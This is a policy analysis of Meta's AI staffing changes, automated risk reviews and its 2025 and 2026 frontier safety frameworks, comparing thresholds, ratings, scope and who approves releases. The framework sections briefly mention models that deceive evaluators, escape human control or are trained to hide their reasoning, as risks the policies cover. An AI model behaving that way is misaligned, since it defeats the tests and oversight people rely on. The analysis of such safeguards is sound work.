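In a memo quoted by Fortune (2025), Wang justified the cuts by saying that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would have "more scope and impact". People familiar with the unit told CNBC that employees considered it bloated and that FAIR and the product teams competed for computing resources. If two teams spend weeks negotiating over the same chips, a smaller organization could well decide faster. But safety reviews also involve conversations that slow decisions, and the passages reporters quoted don't show whether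 Wang had such reviews in mind.

The reports describe the cuts by unit, not by specialty, so it is unclear whether safety or alignment researchers were among the 600. Some may have been, since FAIR had a team working on socially responsible AI. Wang did not end MSL's safety work, and Summer Yue was still a contact for its safety reports the following April and June.

Which units Wang cut may have mattered more than the overall size of the cuts. He spared the group that builds models for release and cut the laboratory that had done basic research for more than a decade, as one would expect from an executive trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

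On 20 May 2026, Meta began a much larger round of layoffs, affecting 8,000 people across the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026). Meta had already published the 2026 framework, so the layoffs could affect how well it carries out the policy but are unlikely to explain the policy's contents.

### The automation of product risk reviews

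Meta also reviews changes to its apps before they launch. For years, people did almost all of this work. They checked whether a new feature for Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook could violate users' privacy, harm children or help spread false or toxic content, and engineers could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. On 31 May 2025, NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, citing internal company documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

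Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system. The decision lists the project's risks and what the team must do about them. Before launching, the team has to verify that it has met those requirements. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves a new kind of risk or the team wants more feedback, and the team decides whether to request a human review.

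Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the system's decisions. Those assurances don't fit well with the other details. If Meta automates nine in ten assessments, it must regard nearly every change to its apps as low-risk. It was also considering whether to automate reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, and none of these sounds routine.

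The audits may catch some mistakes, but only after the decision has been made. The more basic problem is that the people who want to launch a feature now decide whether it needs a human reviewer. Suppose a team changes how Instagram suggests accounts to teenagers. If the engineers consider the change minor, they may never consult a reviewer who would have noticed that it also recommends those teenagers to adult strangers.

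Zvika Krieger, who led the Responsible Innovation team until 2022, told NPR that most engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favorable, saying automation could cut duplicated work and that Meta would need it to move quickly without losing quality, as long as people kept a check on the system. Krieger also saw room for streamlining, so they seem to differ mainly over how far Meta could safely take it.

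Meta began automating risk review before Wang joined in June 2025. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described the change to employees in March as "empowering product teams", and Meta expanded the automation through April and May. Meta's documents suggest that the change would affect people in the European Union less, because the company's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data there.

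### The cuts to the risk organization

In October Protti told the risk organization that Meta needed fewer people. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) dates the cuts to 23 October, one day after those at MSL. Protti gave no number, but *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) cites a New York Times report that more than 100 people lost their jobs. According to insiders, most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and "integrity" risks, Meta's term for problems such as violent posts and falsehoods.

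Protti said better automation and technical controls meant "we don't need as many roles", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. People Matters reported that he also called the cuts a "natural next step" for Meta's compliance program and said human judgment would remain critical for "novel and complex issues". AI would review low-risk product updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review updates of "high or novel risk".

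According to The Week, executives had also grown frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. But Meta still needed the reviews, which are supposed to catch changes that would violate a 2019 order from the US Federal Trade Commission. That order came with a record $5 billion fine over privacy.

Unlike the other accounts, CPO Magazine lists AI safety staff among those affected. If that is right, the cuts went beyond privacy and content. But the article dates Protti's memo to 29 October, five days after The Week quoted from it, so its details may be unreliable. "AI safety" could also refer to issues such as a chatbot's conversations with children, rather than the catastrophic risks in Meta's safety framework.

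### Product reviews and the 2025 framework

The product reviews have no documented role in Meta's release decisions under the 2025 framework. NPR describes a process for approving features in Meta's apps, whereas the framework governs whether the company develops and releases a model. NPR does not mention the framework or suggest that product reviewers had a say in publishing Llama 4's weights in April 2025, when Meta was expanding the automation.

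Both processes could still have applied to the same product launch. When Meta puts a new model into its assistant, for instance, it has to decide whether the model is safe to use and whether the assistant handles people's data properly. A weaker product review could let through a harmful feature without affecting the decision on the model.

The connection may be closer under the 2026 framework, because Meta counts a company-wide risk review before launches among its checks. If Meta runs that review with the same automated system and a smaller staff, the check is weaker than it sounds. But a new model at the limit of what Meta can build should count as "novel" under almost any reading of Protti's rules, so a person should review it.

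### Senior departures

Joelle Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave Meta after eight years (Associated Press, 2025). She had led FAIR since early 2023 and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's AI research chief to exit, jolting US$65 billion investment drive*. She said she was leaving because the race for AI was accelerating, Meta was preparing for its "next chapter", and it was time to make room for other people, according to ABC News' *Meta's head of AI research stepping down*. Her statement doesn't show whether she disagreed with the company's direction.

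Pineau had helped to shape Llama and PyTorch, a set of open-source tools that researchers use to build AI models (McKay, *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure*). In August she became chief AI officer at Cohere, a Canadian AI company (Hemmadi, 2025). She had left Meta a month before Zuckerberg created MSL, so Wang's appointment can't have caused her departure unless she knew of plans that were not yet public.

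LeCun's standing seems to have fallen before he left. When Shengjia Zhao became MSL's chief scientist in July 2025, LeCun remained chief scientist only of FAIR, according to Fortune. The Decoder reported that LeCun, who had been at Meta since 2013, now answered to the 28-year-old Wang.

On 19 November LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year. In a Facebook post quoted by Channels TV (2025), he said he was creating a company to continue his research on "Advanced Machine Intelligence", systems that would understand the physical world, reason and plan. A month later the company, AMI Labs, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, according to Smith (2025). Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) that Meta planned to partner with the company, so they had apparently not fallen out completely.

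LeCun was blunter after he left. He told the Financial Times that Wang was "young" and "inexperienced", and that Zuckerberg had "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" after Llama 4 failed. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, also quotes him predicting that more people would leave. By then LeCun was raising money for a different approach to AI, which gave him an interest in criticizing Meta's.

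Some of Meta's new recruits also left. The Decoder reported departures within weeks of MSL's launch, including that of researcher Rishabh Agarwal, whose reasons were unclear. In September 2026, Andrew Tulloch, a highly paid researcher at TBD Lab, was leaving, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). That report relies on one unnamed person, who said Tulloch had waited until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant.

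The clearest loss of safety expertise came in October 2026, when Meta let the Virtue AI team go. Its three founders had joined only in June, to test and improve Meta's safety protocols (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*). Meta spokesman Andy Stone attributed the split to clashing work styles and said MSL remained focused on safety (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). His explanation is vague enough to cover anything from a personality clash to a dispute over whether a model was safe to launch.

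Santosh Janardhan, the departing infrastructure chief, was an executive, not a scientist. In his memo to staff, he gave no reason for leaving, according to News India Times.

| Date | Person and post | Stated reason | Destination | Authority over the safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 1 April 2025; last day 30 May 2025 | Joelle Pineau, head of FAIR | To "create space for others" | Cohere, as chief AI officer | None documented |
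| Announced 19 November 2025, effective at the end of the year | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist | To continue his research in a new company | AMI Labs | None documented |
| Reported 9 September 2026 | Andrew Tulloch, researcher at TBD Lab | Unclear | Unclear | None documented |
| Reported 2 October 2026 | Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, founders of Virtue AI | Meta ended the arrangement, citing work styles | Not reported | None documented |
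| Announced 11 November 2026, effective early 2027 | Santosh Janardhan, head of infrastructure | None given | Not reported | None documented, though he helped to allocate computing capacity |

### Whether Meta lost anyone in charge of the framework

Nobody in the table is known to have run Meta's safety framework. It is hard to rule out a role for Pineau or LeCun, because Meta did not name the executives responsible for the policy until April 2026, and either scientist could have influenced it informally.

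Pineau is the more plausible candidate. FAIR helped develop the first Llama models, so its leaders had experience with release decisions. But by the time the framework appeared, Ahmad Al-Dahle's generative AI group was responsible for Llama. Pineau announced her departure two months after the framework appeared. LeCun led research and had no documented power to approve or block a release.

The evidence is firmer for the people who left in 2026. By then the framework named two responsible posts, Wang's and that of the Director of Alignment and Risk under him. Bo Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, so none of the three appears to have been the director. Tulloch was a researcher, and Janardhan ran infrastructure. Bo Li is not the same person as Nathaniel Li, the contact on Meta's July 2026 evaluation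 report.

Yue's name disappeared from Meta's model reports in July 2026. This is weak evidence of a change of owner, but nothing stronger is documented.

LeCun's exit is also hard to count as the loss of a safety advocate. Meta's framework is based on the assumption that a language model could soon help cause a catastrophe. LeCun told the Financial Times that language models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", and he had long thought that human-level AI was far away. Those views gave him less reason to worry about the next Llama model. A model well short of superintelligence can still help an attacker break into a power company, but LeCun's views make it unlikely that he was the person at Meta pressing for stricter thresholds.

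LeCun described Meta's new hires as "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they believed too strongly in large language models. People with that belief want to build more powerful models quickly, but they may also take the dangers more seriously than he did. Replacing him with them could therefore have made Meta's safety policy looser or stricter.

The loss of research independence is better documented, although it began before Wang arrived. By April 2025 Pineau reported to the chief product officer, who had a conflict of interest because the team building Llama was also under that office. After June FAIR answered to Wang, who had a similar conflict, and in October he cut its staff. FAIR survived, and Fergus was still leading it in June 2026. But it no longer had LeCun, who was famous enough to contradict the company's strategy in public and would have been awkward for Zuckerberg to dismiss.

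## What the 2025 Frontier AI Framework committed Meta to

Meta published the commitments in its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, four months before it hired Alexandr Wang.

Meta's main promises in the framework were to stop developing a model that made a catastrophe possible and not to release one that brought a catastrophe significantly closer. But Meta defined both conditions narrowly, gave itself ways to resume development after a halt, and left it unclear whether the policy covered a model that only matched its rivals' best models.

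Meta argued for open models when it announced the framework. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* quotes the announcement's claim that open sourcing AI "is not optional; it is essential". In the full announcement, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta tied open models to American economic growth and national security. In the framework itself, Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, so release was the expected result and the tests were there to catch exceptions.

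### From a catastrophic outcome to a test

Meta said it started from catastrophic outcomes because capabilities change as the technology develops and the same skill can be useful or harmful, whereas the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes Meta's "risk thresholds" from other companies' capability thresholds for this reason.

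Meta included a risk only if it met four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta could trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** The harm would be devastating, large in scale and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** Nobody could already bring about the outcome with existing tools, given the scale, cost and type of attacker described.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the effects at once, or there would be no feasible way to repair the damage.

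Six outcomes passed, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons:

- Cyber 1: an automated attack, from start to finish, on a well-defended corporate network.
- Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical, previously unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them.
- Cyber 3: widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale.
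- Chemical and biological 1: the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill.
- Chemical and biological 2: the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled groups.
- Chemical and biological 3: the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled groups.

The scam outcome does not fit the criteria well, because fraud losses build up gradually and a bank or a court can sometimes return the money. Meta may have included scams because they are a familiar problem on its platforms, but it did not explain the choice.

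For the corporate network attack, for example, Meta wrote a threat scenario in which an AI system, without human help, breaks into a fully patched network, finds sensitive data, spreads to other machines, and steals company secrets or demands a ransom. The system does this either quickly or for much less than criminals would charge. Meta then identified the skills a model would need, which it called enabling capabilities. Its example was matching a professional's reliability at solving difficult capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into practice systems.

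Before training a model, Meta would choose a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', to predict the new model's capabilities. It would then test an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, for the enabling capabilities. If the model lacked them, Meta would continue training and watch how it developed. If the model had them, Meta would test whether it could carry out the scenario.

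Meta also said it might run uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. The difference between their results is the model's uplift. Meta would typically repeat its evaluations near the end of training. It would try to give the model the tools that a real attacker might add, which matters for open weights because Meta cannot control what people attach to a model after they download it.

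### The three ratings

The results fed into one of three ratings, and each rating came with a measure and a limit on access:

| Rating | When it applied | What Meta would do | Access and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario that could be enough to cause a catastrophic outcome, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development. Try to reduce the risk to moderate and look for remaining barriers to the outcome, then either re-rate the model or keep it on hold until adequate safeguards exist | Only a small number of experts, with protection against hacking and theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable |
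| High | The model would provide significant uplift toward a threat scenario but would not enable anyone to carry one out | Do not release. Add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate | Only a core research team, with protection against hacking and theft |
| Moderate | The model would not provide significant uplift toward a threat scenario | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the release plan | Depends on the release plan |

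In the security column, Meta qualified its promise to protect critical-risk models with the words "commercially practicable", so it could decide that a precaution cost too much. It attached no such qualification to its promise for high-risk models, which means that, read literally, the policy protected the less dangerous models more firmly. This was probably careless drafting, but it weakened the policy where theft would do the most harm.

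It is also unclear whether the framework allowed Meta to put a model rated high risk into its own products. The appendix defined "release" to include deploying a model internally or in Meta products, which would rule out such use. Elsewhere, Meta wrote only that it would not release such a model externally. The access limit supports the stricter reading, because it restricted the model to a core research team, and a chatbot on Instagram would be available to far more people.

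### How Meta could avoid or lift a halt

In its 2026 change log, Meta summarizes the old measure for critical models as "Stop". In the 2025 text, however, Meta described the trigger in three different ways. In the section on thresholds, a model is critical if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario. In the table of ratings, it is critical only if Meta also cannot mitigate the risk. In the instructions for handling critical models, Meta promised to pause development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario. The most sensible reading is that Meta would pause, try safeguards, and stop for longer only if they failed.

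The phrase "in the proposed deployment context" gave Meta considerable discretion, because a model's risk rating could depend on how Meta planned to release it. If Meta trained a model that could carry out the corporate network attack alone and planned to publish the weights, it should rate the model critical, since anyone could strip out the safeguards. If it planned to offer the model only through its own apps, with filters and account bans, it could decide that it had mitigated the risk and proceed. The distinction is defensible because the danger does differ, but it also means that as early as 2025 Meta could have avoided a halt by keeping a model closed, without amending its policy.

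Meta could also lift a halt by adding threat scenarios to the framework. Each scenario covered only an essential part of the route to a catastrophe, so an attacker might complete that part and still face other obstacles. When a model appeared to reach the critical level, Meta would look for such obstacles, add any it found as new scenarios, and rate the model again, which could lower its rating to high. For example, a model might guide an untrained group through difficult laboratory work, but the group might still be unable to obtain the materials. Meta could add a scenario about obtaining materials, find that the model did not help with it, and resume development. It still could not release the model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

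The idea is reasonable, since there is little point in halting work over a catastrophe that nobody can bring about, but the wording doesn't quite support it. A model is critical if it uniquely enables at least one listed scenario, and adding another scenario does not change that. Meta would also have to decide that the original scenario was no longer enough to cause a catastrophe, and it did not describe how it would decide this.

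The timing is a bigger concern, because Meta would be rewriting the test after an expensive model had failed it, which is what a threshold set in advance is supposed to prevent. Meta said it would put the new scenarios in its public framework, so outsiders would have had some chance to object. But it withheld the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons, which would have made the change hard to judge.

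### Who decided, and by what standard

Meta set no numerical cut-offs for the ratings. It said the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so experts would weigh the evidence. It also had no fixed set of tests for every model. A few scenarios contain rough yardsticks, such as software flaws that would take teams of human experts at least a month to find. Meta did not specify how many of these flaws a model would have to find or how often it would have to succeed.

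Other developers were vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies and gave each less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Meta had a fair point about immature science, but it could have published provisional cut-offs and revised them later.

After product and research teams had reviewed the remaining risk, "a leadership team", whose members Meta did not identify, would decide whether to release the model. The team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta did not list refusal as an option, although its instruction not to release high-risk models implies it. For models below the critical level, Meta would also consider the benefits, which it admitted were hard to quantify.

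Meta planned to keep sharing information through research papers and model cards, but it did not promise to publish a model's rating. These documents would help outsiders only if Meta chose to include the rating and the reasons for it.

Because the framework did not name the members of the leadership team, Zuckerberg could also transfer the decision from one executive to another without revising the text, as he may have done when he put Wang in charge in June 2025.

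### Which models the framework covered

In the introduction, Meta applied the framework to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, but in the appendix it defined frontier AI as models that exceed those capabilities. The difference matters more for a company trying to catch up, whose new models may match the most advanced ones without exceeding them, than for a company in the lead.

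A developer might be six months behind rivals whose closed model could help an amateur cause serious harm, but who filter requests and ban people who misuse it. If the developer then builds an equally capable model and plans to publish the weights, the wording in the introduction requires it to apply its framework, but the wording in the appendix does not, even though this would be the first model of that strength that anyone could run without safeguards. A model slightly weaker than the best closed one would fall outside both definitions and could still be dangerous.

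Meta did not explain how it would make the comparison either. For example, it did not say whether a model that trailed its rivals in general ability but led them in biology would count as exceeding the most advanced models.

Meta called the framework one part of a wider system of AI governance, so a model outside its scope would not necessarily go untested. Meta could also apply the framework to weaker models voluntarily, but that would not be a commitment. Meta later quoted the narrower wording, "exceed", as the definition it was replacing, which suggests it regarded the appendix as the operative text. This scope loophole looks like the most serious one in the framework, because Meta could use it without making any questionable judgment about risk.

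### The first reactions

Some early responses were positive. One reader who worried about the ratings still considered the framework a meaningfully stronger commitment than they had expected from Meta. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (6 February 2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned so hard for open source. The group also credited Meta with considering both state and non-state attackers.

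The praise was reasonable by the standards of the time. METR compared twelve companies' policies in March 2025 and found that only seven, including Meta's, set conditions for halting development. The Midas Project (2025), however, tracked how companies followed through on the promises they made in Seoul and listed Meta among those that had not fulfilled every part.

**The line between high and critical.** Early readers asked whether these two ratings really differed. They are hard to separate because, under the "net new" criterion, an outcome can count as new if it becomes possible at a lower cost. Say a model reduces the price of a network attack from $1 million to $100,000. Meta could call that significant uplift and rate the model high. It could equally well rate the model critical, because an attack for $100,000 was previously impossible. By this reasoning, almost any large saving counts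 as unique enablement if the scenario specifies a small enough budget.

Meta could answer that it defines the scenario before rating a model. If the scenario specifies an attack costing less than $50,000, a model that lowers the price to $100,000 helps an attacker but doesn't meet the scenario, so "high" is the right rating. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) supports this kind of scale, in which levels rise with a model's usefulness in carrying out a predefined scenario. The distinction makes sense if the scenarios are precise, but the ones Meta published are not, since "significantly less" than the black-market price could mean many things. Confusing the two ratings would have affected whether Meta could keep developing a model more than whether it could release one, because both ratings blocked release.

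The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario if another model could do the same. Meta's definitions suggest it does not, because a model meets the test only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. An equally good substitute would therefore normally keep a model below the critical threshold. Meta's uplift studies made a similar comparison, since participants working without the new model could use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

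Meta's rivals used different baselines. An Anthropic threshold that METR quoted in March 2025 made the comparison with the online resources of 2023. By December, according to METR, OpenAI was measuring biological and chemical uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind was using a baseline without generative AI.

A moving baseline can hide a large increase in danger. If an amateur with a search engine has a 1 percent chance of completing some harmful task, and each new generation of models adds three percentage points, the fourth generation raises the chance by 12 points over the search engine but by only three over the third generation. A reviewer might reasonably call that three-point increase insignificant. Stelling and colleagues warn of a related problem, that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could weaken standards together over time.

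Meta's approach fits the marginal-risk test for open releases, and a baseline fixed at 2021 would eventually count help that people could get elsewhere as uplift. But these points justify Meta's approach only if the existing models are open, and Meta's wording, "existing AI models", also covers closed ones. Meta could have avoided most of the problem by measuring uplift against both the 2021 baseline and a newer one that included only openly available models.

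The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta would consider the stricter threshold only if a model had all the enabling capabilities for a scenario. A model that helped with one important step might so escape attention. The high rating partly addresses this objection, because it covers significant help with key tasks even when a model can't complete the whole scenario. But Meta might need an uplift study to detect that help, and it said only that its in-depth evaluations "may" include one.

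All six outcomes involve people who use a model to do harm. None describes an AI system that escapes human control or pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Center for AI Policy found this strange, given that experts expected AI agents to be a major trend in 2025. In METR's March comparison, eight of the twelve policies covered at least one risk connected with autonomy, automated AI research, deception or loss of control, which put Meta in the minority.

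Meta explained in the framework that it wanted to concentrate on urgent dangers it could simulate, rather than spread its efforts across theoretical ones that its technology might never present. It did say its tests should allow for models that deceive their evaluators and for automated AI research that could make a model more capable. Misuse was arguably the right priority for an open-weight developer in early 2025. But the framework had no rating for a model that was dangerous without a malicious user, and Meta didn't add loss of control to the policy until April 2026.

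### The unexplained version 1.1

The copy of Meta's framework in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, is labeled "Version 1.1" and dated 3 February 2025. Meta's change log has no version 1.1 and goes from an "Initial version" on that date to version 2.0 in April 2026. In the archived text, Meta calls the document the first iteration.

It is unclear what version 1.1 changed, if anything. The main provisions were in place within three days of publication, when the Center for AI Policy quoted the "uniquely enable" test and the requirement for all enabling capabilities. METR's March comparison words the threshold passage the same way as the archived copy. Meta may have numbered its first public version 1.1 because it followed an internal draft.

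There are a few faint signs that Meta edited the framework. The archived text refers readers to Section 4.4 for its discussion of benefits, which is in Section 4.3. The announcement preserved by Longterm Wiki has a second date, 14 July 2025, but that probably marks a change to the web page rather than to the framework. In March, METR did not list Meta among the companies that specified when they would run evaluations, but in December it did. Meta may have revised the framework, or METR may have read the same version differently. None of this suggests that Meta changed the ratings or their measures before 2026.

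## What the 2026 revision changed

Meta's rewritten policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta announced it the next day alongside Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. The most visible changes are in the table of ratings, where "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". This was a smaller retreat than the new labels suggest, because the 2025 framework already let Meta release a dangerous model, or resume work on one, once safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta also extended the policy to more models and more kinds of danger, and promised to publish far more about its tests. However, it loosened its limits on who may handle a dangerous model and left the condition for continuing to develop one partly undefined.

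### The two versions side by side

The second column of the table summarizes the policy Meta published in February 2025, and the third summarizes the one it published in April 2026.

| Subject | 2025 framework | 2026 framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for high | Significant uplift toward a threat scenario, without enabling anyone to carry one out | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Hard to tell |
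| Trigger for critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta could not mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stricter |
| Measure at moderate | "Release" | "Deploy" | New label |
| Measure at high | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", once validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Mostly a new label |
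| Measure at critical | "Stop development"; pause, and resume only with adequate safeguards or a lower rating | "Develop with Mitigations"; deploy only at moderate or lower risk, develop only within "acceptable levels" | Looser in the table, similar in the text below it |
| Access at high | A core research team | Heightened access controls on the weights | Looser |
| Access at critical | A small number of experts | Heightened access controls, overseen by a named post | Looser |
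| Domains | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Stricter |
| Decision-makers | An unidentified leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer |
| Definition of frontier AI | Models that exceed the most advanced ones (the introduction also covers models that match them) | Models that pass a test of dangerous capability or a threshold of training computation | Broader |
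| Reporting | An intention to keep sharing model cards and papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release, with the rating and the reasons for it | Stricter |

Meta's change log covers most of these differences but is misleading on two points. Meta writes that "substantially contribute to" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. But the 2025 standard for high risk was significant uplift, and "uniquely enable" remains in 2026 as one of the two routes to a critical rating. Meta also writes that all thresholds "now" permit it to proceed with sufficient safeguards, which wrongly implies that they did not before.

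Meta defines a model as substantially contributing to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and as uniquely enabling the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". The first test is easier to meet. If a gang uses an AI model to write its malware but could have hired a programmer instead, the model may be a material factor in the attack but not an essential one. It is harder to compare "a material factor" with the old "significant uplift" because neither has a numerical threshold.

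The April entry in the change log also doesn't explain why Meta made the changes it lists, although Meta promises in the same document to record a justification there for each update. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement of 8 April, argues in general terms that more capable models need stronger protections, but does not mention that Meta had dropped the word "Stop". Meta promised in Seoul to give its reasons when it changed its approach, but it gave none for this edit, the one most likely to worry people.

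### A model rated high under both versions

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model helps a moderately skilled intruder find a way through a company's network and write malware that common antivirus programs miss. This cuts the job from two months to a week, but a person still has to carry out the attack.

Under the 2025 framework, this is significant uplift, so Meta would rate the model high. It would limit access to a core research team and add safeguards, and it could release the model once the risk was moderate. Under the 2026 framework, the model is a material factor in the attack, and Meta would again rate it high. It would tighten control over the weights, add and test safeguards, and deploy the model once the remaining risk was moderate or lower. Both versions would allow release only if the safeguards worked.

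The new label may reflect a change in what a rating describes. Meta now rates a model before adding safeguards and assesses the residual risk separately, so it can release a model that keeps its high rating. "Do not release" would not suit a model that Meta had properly released. In 2025, Meta seems to have expected a high-rated model to earn a lower rating before release.

Meta now requires more of itself before a release. It has to validate the safeguards and publish the rating and its evidence. But many more people might be able to use the model while that work is going on, because "heightened access controls" could mean a list of twenty researchers or a login that thousands of employees have.

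It is also still unclear whether Meta's staff could use the unprotected model for everyday work. Meta counts internal use as a form of deployment, which would rule out such work. But it says some requirements do not apply to every form of deployment, and in the passage on biological weapons it promises only that it will not deploy such a model externally.

### A model rated critical under both versions

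A second hypothetical model is the only one that can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. In this scenario, Meta plans to publish the model's weights, so safeguards would not be effective. The model would count as critical under both versions of the policy.

Under the 2025 policy, Meta would have paused development and tried to reduce the risk. It would not have resumed until it had identified "adequate" safeguards, unless it could lower the rating by adding a threat scenario.

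In the 2026 table of ratings, Meta allows itself to continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but it doesn't define "acceptable". At the end of the same section, it makes a firmer promise to continue only after it has finished its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It adds that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because ordinary development requires too many people to work with the model. Under that passage, Meta would have to stop work on the imagined model, much as it would have in 2025.

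The two passages conflict when the risk is above moderate but Meta considers it acceptable. For example, Meta might have 300 employees working on a model behind strong security and judge theft so unlikely that it can safely keep training, although releasing the model would be reckless. That judgment could be right, since a secured model is less dangerous than one on the internet. The table permits Meta to continue, but the later passage forbids it, and Meta does not specify which prevails. The 2025 wording was also imprecise, because "adequate" was as vague as "acceptable", but its instruction to "Stop" clearly required a pause while Meta investigated.

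Meta also deleted the procedure that let it add scenarios after a model had failed the test and then lower the rating. Its scenarios are now meant to cover the whole route to a catastrophe rather than one essential part, so finding another obstacle would no longer be a reason to resume work. This is one of the better changes in the revision, but the change log omits it.

The outcome differs most if a rival's closed model can carry out the same attack. Meta's model would then not be unique, so under the 2025 framework it would probably be rated high at most, and development could continue. Under the 2026 framework, Meta must also ask whether continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for instance because a thief might copy the weights during training. If so, the model is rated critical, regardless of what rivals have built or whether Meta plans to release it.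 Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have avoided that rating by planning to keep the model closed.

Under the new trigger, nearly every high-risk model could count as critical, because a model that would help attackers if Meta deployed it would usually also help a thief who stole it. Meta presumably intends to consider how likely theft or misuse by insiders is, but it gives no probability at which a high rating becomes critical. It also mentions stolen weights, internal use and a model acting on its own as routes to harm before deployment, but doesn't explain how to weigh them, so two careful reviewers could give the same model different ratings.

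Meta rewrote the security measures for both levels, but the "commercially practicable" exception still applies only to critical models, the more dangerous kind.

### Who decides

Under the 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer (Alexandr Wang) and the Director of Alignment and Risk jointly assign a model's rating. Both must also confirm any new version of the framework.

Meta is less clear about who can approve a deployment. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the director decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. In another, a deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The second passage is more specific, so the director probably can't release a model alone. It is also doubtful that the director can block a release, since the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. As in 2025, the listed options don't include refusing approval.

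Meta specifies who approves a deployment but not who makes the harder decision of whether to continue developing a critical model. The Chief AI Officer would presumably decide, since he oversees the whole process of testing and safeguards.

The employee reporting channel Meta is developing will also cover serious dangers to the public. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and Meta says it will keep them informed and protect anyone who reports in good faith from retaliation. Reports will go to both the director and the Chief AI Officer, so if an engineer believes one of them broke the rules, the report will reach the person it accuses. This makes anonymity more valuable than it would be elsewhere.

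### Which models the policy covers and what Meta publishes

The new definition of frontier AI closes most of the scope loophole in the 2025 framework. It covers any model that is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the three risk domains than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also covers any model at least as advanced as one Meta has already judged capable of contributing to a catastrophe, and any model Meta trains with at least 10^26 calculations, whatever it can do.

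The comparison with a company's own earlier models matters most when that company is trying to catch up. A new Meta model that trails its rivals in biology but beats Meta's previous model now falls within the framework, whereas Meta could have left it out under the narrower 2025 definition. A model that is weaker in all three domains and takes less computation to train may still fall outside the framework, which seems reasonable unless Meta misjudges its abilities in advance.

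The 2025 framework did not require Meta to publish a model's risk rating. Meta now promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed. In each report, Meta will rate the model's risk before safeguards, justify its view of the risk that remains after them, and explain why it deployed the model. It will also compare the results with those of similar models and describe any problem that could make the tests unreliable, such as training that taught a model to hide its reasoning. Meta may redact trade secrets, but says it will explain redactions where it can.

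Meta has to update the report if the model is involved in a major incident or changes from closed to open.

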